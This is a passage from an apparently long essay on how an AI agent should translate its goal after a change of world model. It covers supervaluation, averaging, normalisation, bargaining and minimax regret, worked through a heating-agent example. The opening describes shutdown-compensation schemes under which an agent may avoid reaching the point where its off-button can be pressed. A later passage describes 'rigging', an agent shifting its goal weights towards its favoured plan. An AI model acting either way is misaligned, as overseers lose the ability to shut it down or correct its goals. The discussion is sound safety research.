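*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a very naive version of compensation, in which shutting down gives the agent the utility it expects once it has reached the point where someone can press the button. Such an agent may still avoid reaching that point, because the compensation only begins there. In another version, the agent receives an offset equal to the best it could do under the old goal minus the best it could do under the new one. A later LessWrong entry, *Utility indifference*, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found this version flawed. The new utility function has a minus sign in the offset, so the offset grows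 when the agent's prospects under the new goal get worse.

The formula is also hard to apply when the agent has just changed models. It compensates the agent with what the agent would have obtained under its old goal, but that goal doesn't rank the new model's states, so the amount is undefined. The designers could use any constant instead, as long as it was the same for every candidate. The agent would then have no preference between A and B, and someone or something else would have to choose.

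## Whether there is a right translation to be uncertain about

Whether there is a right choice between A and B depends on what the owner of the heating agent had in mind when writing "keep the room warm". If the owner meant that people should be comfortable, B is the right translation and adopting A is a mistake, even though A fits every past case. If the owner had never noticed that the air can be warm when the people are not, or the reverse, and had no view about what should happen then, there is no right translation.

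An agent faces *uncertainty* if one candidate translation is right and it doesn't know which. It faces *indeterminacy* if no fact makes any of them right. It can't tell which it faces by comparing the candidates with its old goal, because they fit equally well in both cases.

### What could count as evidence

A and B are utility functions over the same new model, so they don't disagree about how warm the air will be or how people will feel. A thermometer reading is exactly as likely if A is the right translation as if B is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence $e$, therefore gives such a reading no effect:

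$$\frac{P(B \mid e)}{P(A \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid B)}{P(e \mid A)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(A)}$$

Here $P(B)$ is the probability that B is the right translation. The middle fraction is 1 for anything the agent learns about the room alone, so learning it doesn't change the odds.

Observing the world can still show the agent which candidates to consider. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety interview podcast AXRP, Armstrong describes a set of images that each show either two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. A program that learns to tell the two classes apart could rely on the top digit, the bottom digit, or a single curve in either. If it later meets images of a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If it meets images in which the halves of a digit vary separately, the useful candidates are different.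 The heating agent likewise learned from draughts and radiant heat that its goal had two candidate translations, but not which to pursue.

Evidence that favours one candidate translation must concern the people who set the goal. The most direct evidence is what they intended. "Child" can mean a son or daughter of any age or a person who has not grown up, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that a speaker can declare which sense she meant. Their other preferences can also be evidence. If 60% of owners who meant B would complain about draughts, and only 20% of owners who meant A would, then a complaint triples the odds that an owner meant B.

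The purpose of the goal is another clue to the right translation. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, asks how a machine should treat his wish for a high bank balance as circumstances change. Armstrong would find out what Filan wants the money for. People usually heat a living room for whoever is sitting in it, which favours B. The same reasoning would favour A in a greenhouse that people only walk through. But the owner may have shown no relevant preference, or may have heated the room for several reasons that now conflict.

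### Uncertainty that nothing could resolve

Uncertainty about a goal must be resolvable by some conceivable observation if it is to function as uncertainty, argues Yudkowsky, in *Moral uncertainty*. One of his examples is an agent that values eating cake at €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at €10 if he didn't. This agent has a reason to study history, though it will never be completely sure. In another example, the agent's goal depends on a fair quantum coin that somebody flipped inside a sealed box and then destroyed with explosives. The goal is $U$ if the coin landed heads and $V$ if it landed tails. Nothing the agent can see or do bears on the coin, so the expected utility of every plan is

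$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[U] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[V] = \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12 U + \tfrac12 V\big]$$

The agent will always behave as if it had one fixed goal, an even blend of the two, so it has no reason to ask questions about its goal or keep its options open in case it learns more. The same is true of a heating agent that weights A and B at one half each if no observation, including anything the owner says, would change those weights.

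This is a good test of whether uncertainty affects what an agent does. But it doesn't show whether there is a right answer, since the sealed coin did land one way or the other. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) separates the two issues with an invented word. Suppose "nice" numbers are those greater than 15. We may never prove whether there are infinitely many nice twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19), but the question is not vague.

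An agent can also pass Yudkowsky's test when there is no right answer. A parent's reply would settle the goal of the child choosing a career, even if neither banking nor medicine had been the right career beforehand.

### Concepts with several heirs

Indeterminacy is hard to establish because people can always hope for a better method of inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a boy whose mother cannot tell by looking whether he is obese. She can calculate his body mass index and, if that is inconclusive, consult a chart of weight for height. He is a *relative* borderline case if some method would settle the question and an *absolute* one if no possible method would.

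Absolute cases are most likely when we apply a concept to circumstances nobody had considered. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine held that we can translate any language, even our own, in several incompatible but equally adequate ways. "The same person" could mean having the same body or the same memories, and ordinary life has never separated the two. If a prince and a cobbler woke up with each other's memories, either answer about who was who would fit everything we had said before. Similarly, A and B both fit the heating agent's past cases.

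Armstrong uses warmth as an example of a concept with more than one heir. Physicists define temperature by how energy changes with entropy, a measure of disorder. Their concept descends from the everyday idea that it feels hot today, but so does the concept of how warm a person feels. He thinks that physics usually supplies a single heir, although he allows that physicists may have discarded others. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that mass is an exception. On his view, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Newtonians who spoke of "mass" partly referred to proper mass, which doesn't depend on speed, and partly to relativistic mass, which increases with it, and no fact determines which one they meant. An agent with the goal of increasing a particle's mass could do so in the relativistic sense just by speeding it up.

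Moral concepts probably have more valid translations than physical ones. Armstrong describes legal equality as distilled from many feelings about fairness that often conflict, and he thinks people who started again from the same feelings might arrive at something quite different. Yet he regards legal equality as a success, and he thinks "all men are created equal" led fairly directly to votes for women, though its writers did not intend that. He concludes that there is no "true essence of human value" for an AI to find. If he is right, extending human values to new situations partly means inventing them, and some ways of doing so are still much better than others.

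An agent can conclude too soon that no translation is the right one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many physicists stopped investigating whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after the physicist Ernst Mach ridiculed the question, though it did have an answer. An agent that wrongly assumes uncertainty will waste some effort looking for evidence, but one that wrongly assumes indeterminacy may ignore what its owner really meant. It seems safer to start by assuming uncertainty.

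The search may fail even after the agent has consulted people's preferences about their preferences, such as a wish for consistent or simple values. Armstrong then advises accepting a conservative mixture of the candidates. One way is to add up the logarithms of their scores, so that each candidate has diminishing returns. A plan that scores 9 on one candidate and 1 on another then does worse than a plan that scores 5 on both, although the totals are equal. He calls the mixture a placeholder rather than a full method.

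The mixture doesn't work when candidates are direct opposites. Filan imagines wanting his bank balance to be high until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and low after that. Armstrong replies that such a strange preference would leave traces in what Filan says and does, so a machine that finds no such traces should ignore the possibility. This is a good answer for the bank balance, where one candidate contains an unexplained reversal, but it doesn't help with the two identical rooms, where each candidate is the reverse of the other and neither is stranger than the other.

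### Sharpenings and supervaluation

Philosophers of vagueness have worked out what we can say when no fact settles a question. Fine describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. Suppose the only rules for using "nice" are that numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not. The rules leave 13, 14 and 15 open. A *sharpening* is a way of completing the rules without contradicting what they already settle, so one sharpening may count 14 as nice and another may not, but every one counts 16. (Fine speaks of precisifications. "Sharpening" is the later and friendlier term.)

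According to *supervaluation*, the account that Fine defends, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening and false if it is false on every sharpening. Otherwise it is neither. "16 is nice" is true and "14 is nice" is neither, but "14 is either nice or not nice" is true, because it holds wherever we draw the line. If we treat A and B as the two sharpenings of "warm", the warm-room table gives these results:

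| Claim | Under A | Under B | By supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle heating is better than doing nothing | true | true | true |
| The furnace is the best plan | true | false | neither |
| The panels are the best plan | false | true | neither |
| The best plan is either the furnace or the panels | true | true | true |
| Gentle heating is the best plan | false | false | false |

The fourth claim is true even though neither of its parts is true. By the same reasoning, "either A or B is the right translation" is true on both sharpenings, while "A is the right translation" is neither true nor false. Someone who believes the goal is indeterminate can therefore agree that one of the candidates is right, but will deny that there is any fact about which.

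### Choosing when no fact settles the matter

Supervaluation classifies claims, but an agent also needs to act. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, considers a man called Alpha who cares only about his own future. Alpha is about to enter a machine, and someone called Omega will come out. Alpha can make Omega rich by investing a small sum now. If Alpha is Omega, investing has a utility of 100 and refusing has a utility of 10. If he isn't, the utilities are −100 and −90.

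If the machine gave Alpha an even chance of survival, investing would have an expected utility of 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. But suppose the machine alters its occupant so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Then Alpha can't use a one-half chance of survival to calculate expected utility. Williams proposes that an action is permissible if it is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may either invest or refuse. He adds that Alpha should choose at random, giving each action a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best.

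In the warm room, this rule permits the furnace and the panels but forbids gentle heating, which is a compromise between them. Williams accepts this kind of result. If it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive, his theory permits an excellent, expensive treatment or no treatment, but forbids a cheap, mediocre one. But Armstrong's mixture is a way to find compromises such as gentle heating.

The first half of Williams's proposal would not stop an agent from choosing the easiest translation. He notes that an optimist could always take the action with the highest utility on any sharpening, which here is the furnace. Choosing at random removes that bias. However, Williams distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to flip a coin, and his theory forbids the coin flip. Flipping a coin between the furnace and the panels has an expected utility of 3 under A and 0 under B, so it is not the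 best option under either. It is hard to see how to apply this distinction to a program whose random choices all come from a random-number generator.

Alpha must also stick to his choice. If he invests and then cancels for half his money back, he ends up with 5 or −95. Whether or not he is Omega, that is worse than refusing at the start. Williams's theory therefore says that each action rules out the sharpenings on which it was not the best. On one version, which Williams finds attractive, Alpha makes up his mind by investing and comes to believe that he is Omega. A heating agent that worked this way and happened to run the furnace would from then on believe that "warm" referred to the air.

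In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss objects to Williams's theory and proposes alternatives. She defends the view that no basic rule of rationality connects what a person thinks or does at different times, which leaves little room for a basic duty to stick to an earlier arbitrary choice. Williams claims only to have described a theory on which inconstant choices are rational, and he doubts that what holds for personal identity holds for all indeterminacy. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, he surveys three kinds of approach and writes that it is too early to tell which will succeed. So his theory is a weak reason to reject gentle heating. Also, Alpha is choosing for himself, whereas the heating agent acts for an owner who may much prefer a compromise to a machine's arbitrary judgement.

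### Weights and replies

Under uncertainty, a weight of one half on A is the probability that A is right. Evidence about the owner should change that weight, and a plan with a high average across the candidates is a good bet on what the owner meant. Under indeterminacy, there is no fact about which candidate is right, so the weight can't be the probability of one. Williams instead uses the share of sharpenings on which a claim is true, which follows the same mathematical rules as a probability.

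That share depends on how we count. A and B get one half each, but if we split B into "people's hands feel warm" and "people's feet feel warm", A's share falls to one third, although nobody has learned anything about the owner. Williams allows sharpenings to count unequally, but then somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Such a weight expresses a policy about how to treat the candidates.

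Under uncertainty, an owner's reply of "I meant the people" is a report, which may be false if the owner has forgotten or misunderstood the question, whereas under indeterminacy it is a decision. Fine holds that a linguistic decision can close a gap in meaning by extending the meaning without changing it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker can't make an ordinary word like "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. An owner presumably has more authority over their own instruction than over an English word, and can decide what the agent should do from now on, but that decision isn't evidence of what the instruction meant before.

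Indeterminacy matters for rigging because, until the owner decides, no fact outside the agent's control determines the right goal. The counterfactual remedy could supply such a fact if the owner would have given the same answer however the question was asked.

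## Averaging across the translations

Whether a weight stands for a probability or a policy, the agent can use it in the same way. *Averaging* means choosing the plan with the highest weighted mean utility across the candidate translations:

$$\max_p \sum_i w_i\, U_i(p)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on candidate $i$, and the weights add up to 1. With a weight of one half on each of A and B, the warm-room plans have these means:

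| Plan | A: air temperature | B: how warm people feel | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Furnace | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Radiant panels | −4 | 6 | 1 |
| Gentle heating | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Draught-proofing | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The agent chooses gentle heating because the average includes both the furnace's 10 and its −6. In the free choice, it could ignore the −6.

Most of the literature on this rule concerns *moral uncertainty*, uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. Moral theories take the place of candidate translations, and philosophers call the rule maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives two arguments for it. The first is that we use the same decision theory for the weather and for elections, so we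 need a special reason to use a different one for morality. The second is that the rule takes account of how much is at stake, as drivers do when they wear seat belts without expecting to crash, because a crash would be much worse than the inconvenience.

Averaging also respects unanimity, because a plan that is better than another under every candidate has the higher mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a rough converse, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He derived a form of utilitarianism, which adds up people's utilities, from the assumptions that a decision-maker follows expected utility theory, treats people impartially and never overrides a unanimous preference. Without impartiality, similar reasoning leads to a weighted sum, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

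### One blended goal

An agent that averages with fixed weights behaves as if it had a single goal, here ½A + ½B, like the agent whose goal depended on a coin in a sealed box. The last column of the table shows the scores under that goal. These scores don't show how much A and B disagree, so the agent has no reason to be cautious about the disagreement. Suppose a much bigger furnace scored 60 under A and −52 under B. Its mean would be 4, so the agent would prefer it to gentle heating, just as it would prefer a plan that scored 4 under both.

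Averaging also ignores spread when it scores draught-proofing, so it gives that plan no credit for doing equally well under A and B, and the agent never chooses it, whatever the weights. Gentle heating on two evenings out of three, with the panels on the third, would score 2 per evening under A and 2.67 under B. This is at least as good as draught-proofing under both candidates, so at any weights either gentle heating or the panels must have a mean at least as high as draught-proofing's.

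Averaging also doesn't always remove the pull towards the easy translation. The averaging agent chose gentle heating because a good compromise was available. If the furnace and the panels were the only plans, it would run the furnace, as it did when it picked its own translation. Armstrong's Cake or Death agent also averaged, and with no compromise available it compared half of three deaths with half of one cake.

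### Averaging goals and averaging maps

De Blanc translates a goal by finding a map from new states to old ones, so an agent could average the maps instead of the goals. In the example of the two identical rooms, averaging the two perfect maps gives each room a utility of ½, the same as averaging the two goals, so the agent is indifferent between the rooms either way.

The blended map describes the world poorly, though. If an agent in room 1 takes the action "stay", the new model predicts that it will still be in room 1, but a prediction that goes through the blended map and back gives each room a probability of one half. The divergence between the two predictions is $\ln 2$. It is the same for both starting rooms, both actions and both directions of translation, so the total error is $8 \ln 2$.

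Averaging the goals initially recommends the same plans as blending the maps, but the agent keeps both perfect maps. If it later finds a record showing that it was in room *a* when it was in room 1, it can put all its weight on the first map. An agent that stored only the blend would have to translate its goal again from the beginning.

In the corridor example, de Blanc's method produces a blend of translations. If the goal were to stand at the third of the four old places, his best map would give the five new places utilities of (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). These are a weighted average of two definite translations. One treats the middle place as the old second place, which gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and the other treats it as the old third place, which gives (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). The second translation's weight of 0.496 came from the search for a good fit, not from considering what the goal's owner would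 want.

Because of this number, the agent would rather stand in the middle for certain than take a 45% chance of reaching the fourth place and otherwise end up somewhere worthless. That is a reasonable bet if the middle place either is or isn't the one the owner meant. If there is no fact about which old place the middle one corresponds to, the agent has no uncertain outcome to bet on.

### How large is a unit of warmth?

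If we triple every number in column B, the preferences it represents stay the same, but the panels now have a mean of 7 and gentle heating a mean of 4, so the agent installs the panels. It chooses gentle heating only if the multiplier is between 5/7 (about 0.71) and 1.8. With a smaller multiplier it runs the furnace, and with a larger one it installs the panels. Tripling B's numbers at equal weights leads to the same choice as leaving them alone and giving B a weight of ¾, so changing a unit has the same effect as changing a weight.

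Changing a zero point doesn't change the order of the plans. For example, adding 5 to every number in column B adds 2.5 to every mean. This is an improvement on the free choice, where adding 5 to column B switched the agent from A to B.

Makins calls the difficulty with units the Scale Problem and illustrates it with a lottery winner who could donate to an effective malaria charity or help family. The winner gives a weight of 0.4 to a theory that scores the charity at 1,000 and family at 10, and a weight of 0.6 to a theory that scores the charity at 40 and family at 60. The means are 424 for the charity and 40 for family, so averaging favors donating. Dividing the first theory's scores by 100 changes none of its preferences, but the means become 28 for the charity and about 36 for family, so averaging now favors helping family.

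Some philosophers conclude that comparisons between moral theories are impossible, while others look for something the theories share. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person is sure that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does too. A theory that values only welfare and one that values both can plausibly give a unit of welfare the same worth, which puts them on one scale. The method has limited scope in ethics, because a utilitarian and a follower of Kant may share no such unit.

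It should work better for translations, because all the candidates descend from one old goal. The designers of Arbital's diamond machine never decided whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Whether a candidate includes carbon-14 or excludes it, an atom of carbon-12 in a diamond keeps the value it always had, so that atom can serve as the common unit. If the two candidates get equal weight, an atom of carbon-14 is worth half as much, and the machine will use carbon-14 only if it takes less than half the resources per atom. In the warm room, both candidates should likewise agree on how much better it is for the air and the people to be warm than for both to be cold.

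However, agreement in the old cases doesn't limit how far the candidates diverge in new ones. In the example of learning from ratings, rewards of 3 for warm air and −2 for felt warmth fitted the evidence as well as ½ and ½ did. Candidates like these share a common unit, but one may still produce much larger numbers than the others.

### Giving each candidate an equal say

When candidates have no common ground, we can rescale them by a fixed procedure called *normalisation*. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the distance between the best and worst available options as equal for every theory. In the warm room, that distance is 14 under A and 12 under B, so we divide A's column by 14 and B's by 12. Gentle heating still has the highest mean.

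Now suppose the agent can also set off the fire sprinklers, which would score −4 under A and −54 under B. Nobody would choose this plan, since it is worse than doing nothing under both candidates. But it stretches the distance between best and worst under B from 12 to 60:

| Plan | Mean without sprinklers | Mean with sprinklers |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Furnace | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Radiant panels | 0.11 | −0.09 |
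| Gentle heating | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Draught-proofing | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Sprinklers | – | −0.59 |

The other differences under B, including the discomfort the furnace causes, now look small, so the agent runs the furnace. Anyone who wanted that result could have produced it by adding the sprinklers to the agent's list of plans.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) compare several such procedures in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* and tentatively favour equalising the variance, a measure of how widely a theory's scores spread around their mean. They formalise the idea that each theory should have an equal say in two different ways, and find that only variance normalisation follows from reasonable assumptions under both.

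If we equalise the variance over the plans in the table, the agent chooses gentle heating without the sprinklers and the furnace with them, so changing the statistic doesn't solve the problem. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this way of applying any of the procedures, in which each decision has its own scale, partly because it leads to cycles. With only two options, each theory's scores always differ by the same amount after rescaling, so equally weighted theories simply vote. Imagine three candidates that rank the plans like this:

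1. furnace, gentle heating, panels
2. gentle heating, panels, furnace
3. panels, furnace, gentle heating

The furnace is better than gentle heating under two of the three translations, gentle heating is better than the panels under two, and the panels are better than the furnace under two. An agent that would pay a little for each improvement could keep paying to switch between the three options for ever.

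Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore set the scale once, across all the sets of options that the agent might face, weighted by their probability. Adding the sprinklers to tonight's list then doesn't change the scale, which already allows for that possibility. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that there is a principled way to do so over infinitely many possible options. For a heating agent, the designers could at least list the equipment that it is likely to meet. Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that no normalisation is independent of irrelevant options, such as the sprinklers, if it respects unanimity and doesn't simply let one theory dictate.

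Giving each translation an equal say may also be the wrong aim. The owner might care intensely about comfort if B is right, but only mildly about air temperature if A is right. In that case, B's larger numbers contain information that normalisation discards. Normalisation is most useful when we have no reason to think the difference in size means anything.

### A small weight on a large number

Suppose the agent gives a weight of 1% to a third candidate, C, in which "warm" means warm enough to stop the pipes from freezing. A and B share the remaining weight equally. The pipes run along the windows, so under C draught-proofing scores 100 and the other plans score 0. Draught-proofing has a mean of 2.98 and gentle heating 2.97, so the agent chooses draught-proofing. If draught-proofing scored 1,000 under C, its mean would be 11.98, and A and B would hardly matter.

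Philosophers call this *swamping*. Makins points out that it is a consequence of the rule's sensitivity to stakes. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the 100 reflects real stakes. If frozen pipes would flood the house, a 1% chance that the owner had them in mind may well deserve this much influence, just as a small chance of a crash is reason enough to wear a seat belt. But if the 100 is only an artefact of how somebody wrote down C, the agent is acting on a candidate that it almost entirely disbelieves.

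An agent could ignore candidates whose weights fall below some threshold, but the threshold would be arbitrary, and dividing any candidate into enough narrower versions would eliminate it. A cap on utilities would also limit swamping, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that an agent near the cap would be extremely averse to risk, since further gains would count for almost nothing. In this example, equalising the distance between each candidate's best and worst utilities limits C to 1% of the influence and restores gentle heating, but the agent might then ignore a real flood.

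Makins proposes that we measure how much the person choosing would want an option, supposing that a theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. All the numbers then measure one person's desires, so they share a unit. For the heating agent, the relevant person would be the owner, so we would ask how much the owner would pay for the furnace, supposing that "warm" referred to the air. Whoever sets the scale needs to know the owner's wishes, and an owner who had never separated A from B may have no ready answer.

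### Bargaining between the candidates

Another response to the problem of units is to stop adding utilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop a suggestion by Nick Bostrom and others that we imagine moral theories as delegates to a parliament. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a similar picture, in which each theory's representative receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to the theory's weight.

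In the warm room example, representatives of A and B might begin by running the furnace one evening and the panels the next. This averages 3 per evening under A and 0 under B. Gentle heating scores 5 under A and 1 under B, so both would agree to switch to it.

A 2019 draft by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt sets out the mathematics, which they adapt from the *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard tool in economics. The agent maximises

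$$\prod_i \big(U_i(p) - d_i\big)^{w_i}$$

over plans that are at least as good as $d$ under every candidate. Here $d$ is the *disagreement point*, the result if the representatives reach no deal. Tripling B's unit multiplies every plan's product by the same factor, and shifting B's zero point cancels out in the subtraction, so neither affects the choice.

The disagreement point has a large effect, however, and there is no fact about what would happen if imaginary delegates failed to agree. The draft lists several possible disagreement points, and the next table applies three of them to the warm room with equal weights. Under the theory, the agent can mix plans at random, so some solutions are lotteries.

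| Disagreement point | Utilities (A, B) | Solution | Solution with sprinklers available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | (0, 0) | gentle heating 82%, panels 18% | the same |
| Each candidate's worst result | (−4, −6) | gentle heating | furnace |
| A random candidate gets its best plan | (3, 0) | gentle heating 99%, panels 1% | the same |

With the worst results as the disagreement point, the sprinklers cause the same problem as they did for normalisation. They score −54 under B, so the furnace's −6 counts as a large gain. The draft also suggests excluding any plan that is worse than some alternative under every translation, which would restore gentle heating as the choice.

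In the draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of averaging. In the version published in 2024, they leave open whether bargaining is better than averaging on a normalised scale. For an agent choosing between translations, bargaining is most attractive when the translations have no common ground but there is an obvious disagreement point, such as leaving the heating off.

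### Where the weights come from

Equal weights seem natural when the candidates fit the old goal equally well, but the agent's choice can then depend on how we count the candidates. If we split B into warm hands and warm feet, each with B's scores, equal weights give the panels a mean of 2.67 and gentle heating 2.33. The agent then installs the panels because we counted B as two candidates. Giving each version half of B's original weight would avoid this, but then somebody has to judge that they are versions of one candidate.

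The measure of fit can't break the tie, so better weights have to come from knowledge of people. Designers could survey owners of heating systems and weight each translation by the share who meant it. The survey wouldn't need to be precise, because gentle heating has the highest mean whenever A's weight is between about 36% and 58%. These weights would be probabilities if there is a fact about what this owner meant, and closer to votes if there isn't.

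Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, also start by weighting each moral theory by the share of people who endorse it, but then adjust the weights separately for each action. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country must choose between a burning hospital room with scarce insulin and one with an unconscious patient. The robot has too little time to predict reliably what saving the insulin would achieve, so they reduce the weight on utilitarianism when evaluating the insulin room.

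This adjustment can override unanimity. In one case, the robot divides its weight between act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules except in novel situations:

| | Insulin room: weight × score | Patient's room: weight × score |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 × 1 | 0.13 × 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 × 4 | 0.87 × 3 |
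| Total | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot saves the patient, although both theories give the insulin room a higher score. Szabo and Modgil prove that averaging can go wrong in this way whenever the circumstances can push the weights far enough and some theory's score for the worse action exceeds another theory's score for the better one. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, which appeared in admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Women had the higher admission rate in most of the largest departments, but men had the higher rate overall because more women applied to the departments that were harder to get into. Szabo and Modgil think the result reveals a limitation of methods that ignore context and need not be a defect in their own.

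But the robot's choice depends on an arbitrary zero point. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, its preferences stay the same, but the totals become 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient. The zero point cancels out only if each theory has the same weight for every plan. An agent that could influence the circumstances could also raise the weight of the theory that scored its favourite plan highest, which is a form of rigging. It seems better to account for unreliable predictions in each plan's expected utility under each theory, and to let the weights measure only how much we trust the theories.

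### Keeping more goals in play

Another approach is to replace a short list of candidates with a broad range of possible goals. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider an agent that has learned two conflicting reward functions. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, but her past choices suggest that she prefers cake. At least one of the learning methods must have made a mistake, so the agent can't combine the evidence in the usual way, which assumes that both methods are sound. They propose that the agent "retreat to a position of uncertainty".

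The breadth of the range makes no difference to an agent that must act at once and will learn nothing more. Averaging over many blends of two goals gives the same choice as using the average blend. It matters to an agent that can gather more information, because such an agent should keep the options that it may later want. An assistant booking a flight for Alice can choose between these:

| Flight | Utility if time matters most | Utility if cost matters most | Mean |
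|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

With simple averaging, the assistant books the $2 flight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think it should instead keep goals that would lead to each of the four flights and check with Alice.

They call their own method *Multitask Inverse Reward Design*. It blends behaviour instead of numbers:

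1. Choose a random proportion $b$.
2. Simulate a set of behaviour in which a share $b$ comes from an agent pursuing the first reward function and the rest from an agent pursuing the second.
3. Find a single reward function that would explain the whole set.
4. Repeat to build up a range of reward functions.

The method blends behaviour because adding rewards can discard something that both agents do. In a small example in the paper's appendix, two reward functions have best states that share a feature neither function rewards. The sum of the two functions is highest in a third state, which lacks that feature. If designers checked each function by watching how an agent behaved under it, the shared feature is evidence of what they wanted, so the method preserves it.

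Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that pursuing any reward function in the range gives, on average, a mixture of the results of pursuing the two originals. The agent therefore does at least as well by the true reward as it would by following the worse of the two. But this also rules out good compromises. In the warm room, any mixture of the furnace's and the panels' results that scores 5 under A scores about −1.7 under B, whereas gentle heating scores 5 under A and 1 under B. The method suits conflicting signals from people better than rival translations, because nobody has watched an agent run the furnace and approved of the result.

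One experiment compared several methods in a small simulated kitchen, where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. The agent received a penalty for losing the ability to pursue a goal in its range. One reward function valued toast at 1, and the other valued cake at between 0.01 and 0.7. The best behaviour was to make dough, which is useful for both, and then stop. An agent using a simple sum of the two reward functions always made toast. The new method and a variant of it let the toast reward override the cake reward least often, though they sometimes led the agent to do nothing.

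The variant also combines the separate parts of the two reward functions, which produces a wider range of goals. In another test, both functions valued pasta at 1, while one valued cake at 3 and the other valued toast at 3. The original method made dough, which rules out pasta, but the variant kept the flour in case both large rewards were mistakes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider each result correct by a different standard. Making dough is right if we trust the two functions where they agree, since both rank pasta second.

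## Guarding against the worst translation: maximin and minimax regret

An averaging agent accepts a very bad result under one candidate translation if good results under the others outweigh it. It preferred a bigger furnace, with 60 under A and −52 under B, to gentle heating. Two rules from statistics limit such losses, and neither needs weights. *Maximin* means choosing the plan whose utility under its worst candidate is highest:

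$$\max_p \min_i U_i(p)$$

*Minimax regret* means choosing the plan whose largest shortfall from any candidate's best plan is smallest:

$$\min_p \max_i \Big[\max_q U_i(q) - U_i(p)\Big]$$

The best plan in the warm room scores 10 under A (the furnace) and 6 under B (the radiant panels), so the regrets are as follows:

| Plan | A | B | Worst utility | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
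|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Furnace | 10 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Radiant panels | −4 | 6 | −4 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Gentle heating | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Draught-proofing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

A maximin agent draught-proofs the windows, because that plan never scores below 2. An agent that minimises its largest regret chooses gentle heating, which scores 5 less than the best plan whichever candidate translation is right.

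Neither rule uses weights, so neither has averaging's counting problem. Splitting B into warm hands and warm feet, each with B's scores, doesn't change any worst case or regret. But the rules also ignore most evidence. If the owner complains about draughts every evening, B may become 99% likely, but both agents will act as before until A is impossible.

### Wald and Savage

The statistician Abraham Wald put the idea in the title of a 1945 article, *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, and developed it in a 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*. Wald considers a person who must draw a conclusion from data without knowing which probability distribution produced them. A procedure's *risk* under a given distribution is the expected loss from wrong conclusions plus the expected cost of collecting the data. Wald's minimax solution is the procedure whose greatest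 risk is smallest, so it is maximin with losses in place of utilities.

Wald thought this reasonable when a prior distribution (weights assigned before seeing the data) "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Both cases arise in translation, since the prior does not exist under indeterminacy and is unknown under uncertainty.

According to a biography published by the University of St Andrews, there is disagreement about how much Wald owed to a 1928 paper by John von Neumann, who founded game theory. Wald's mathematics is nearly the same as von Neumann's. A maximin agent behaves as if an opponent will see its plan and then choose the translation that makes the plan look worst. The main reason to doubt the rule is that the owner of a heating system is not such an opponent.

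Minimax regret is usually credited to the statistician L. J. Savage, though he disclaims most of the originality in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954) and says that Wald had foreshadowed it. He used the term "loss" because he thought "regret" too emotional. He defended the rule with an example. If a friend with a tip from his broker urges you to choose a different plan, you can reply that you can't lose more than a certain small amount with yours, whatever turns out to be true, and that he can't promise the same. Savage found this persuasive only when that amount is small compared with what you might lose with other serious options.

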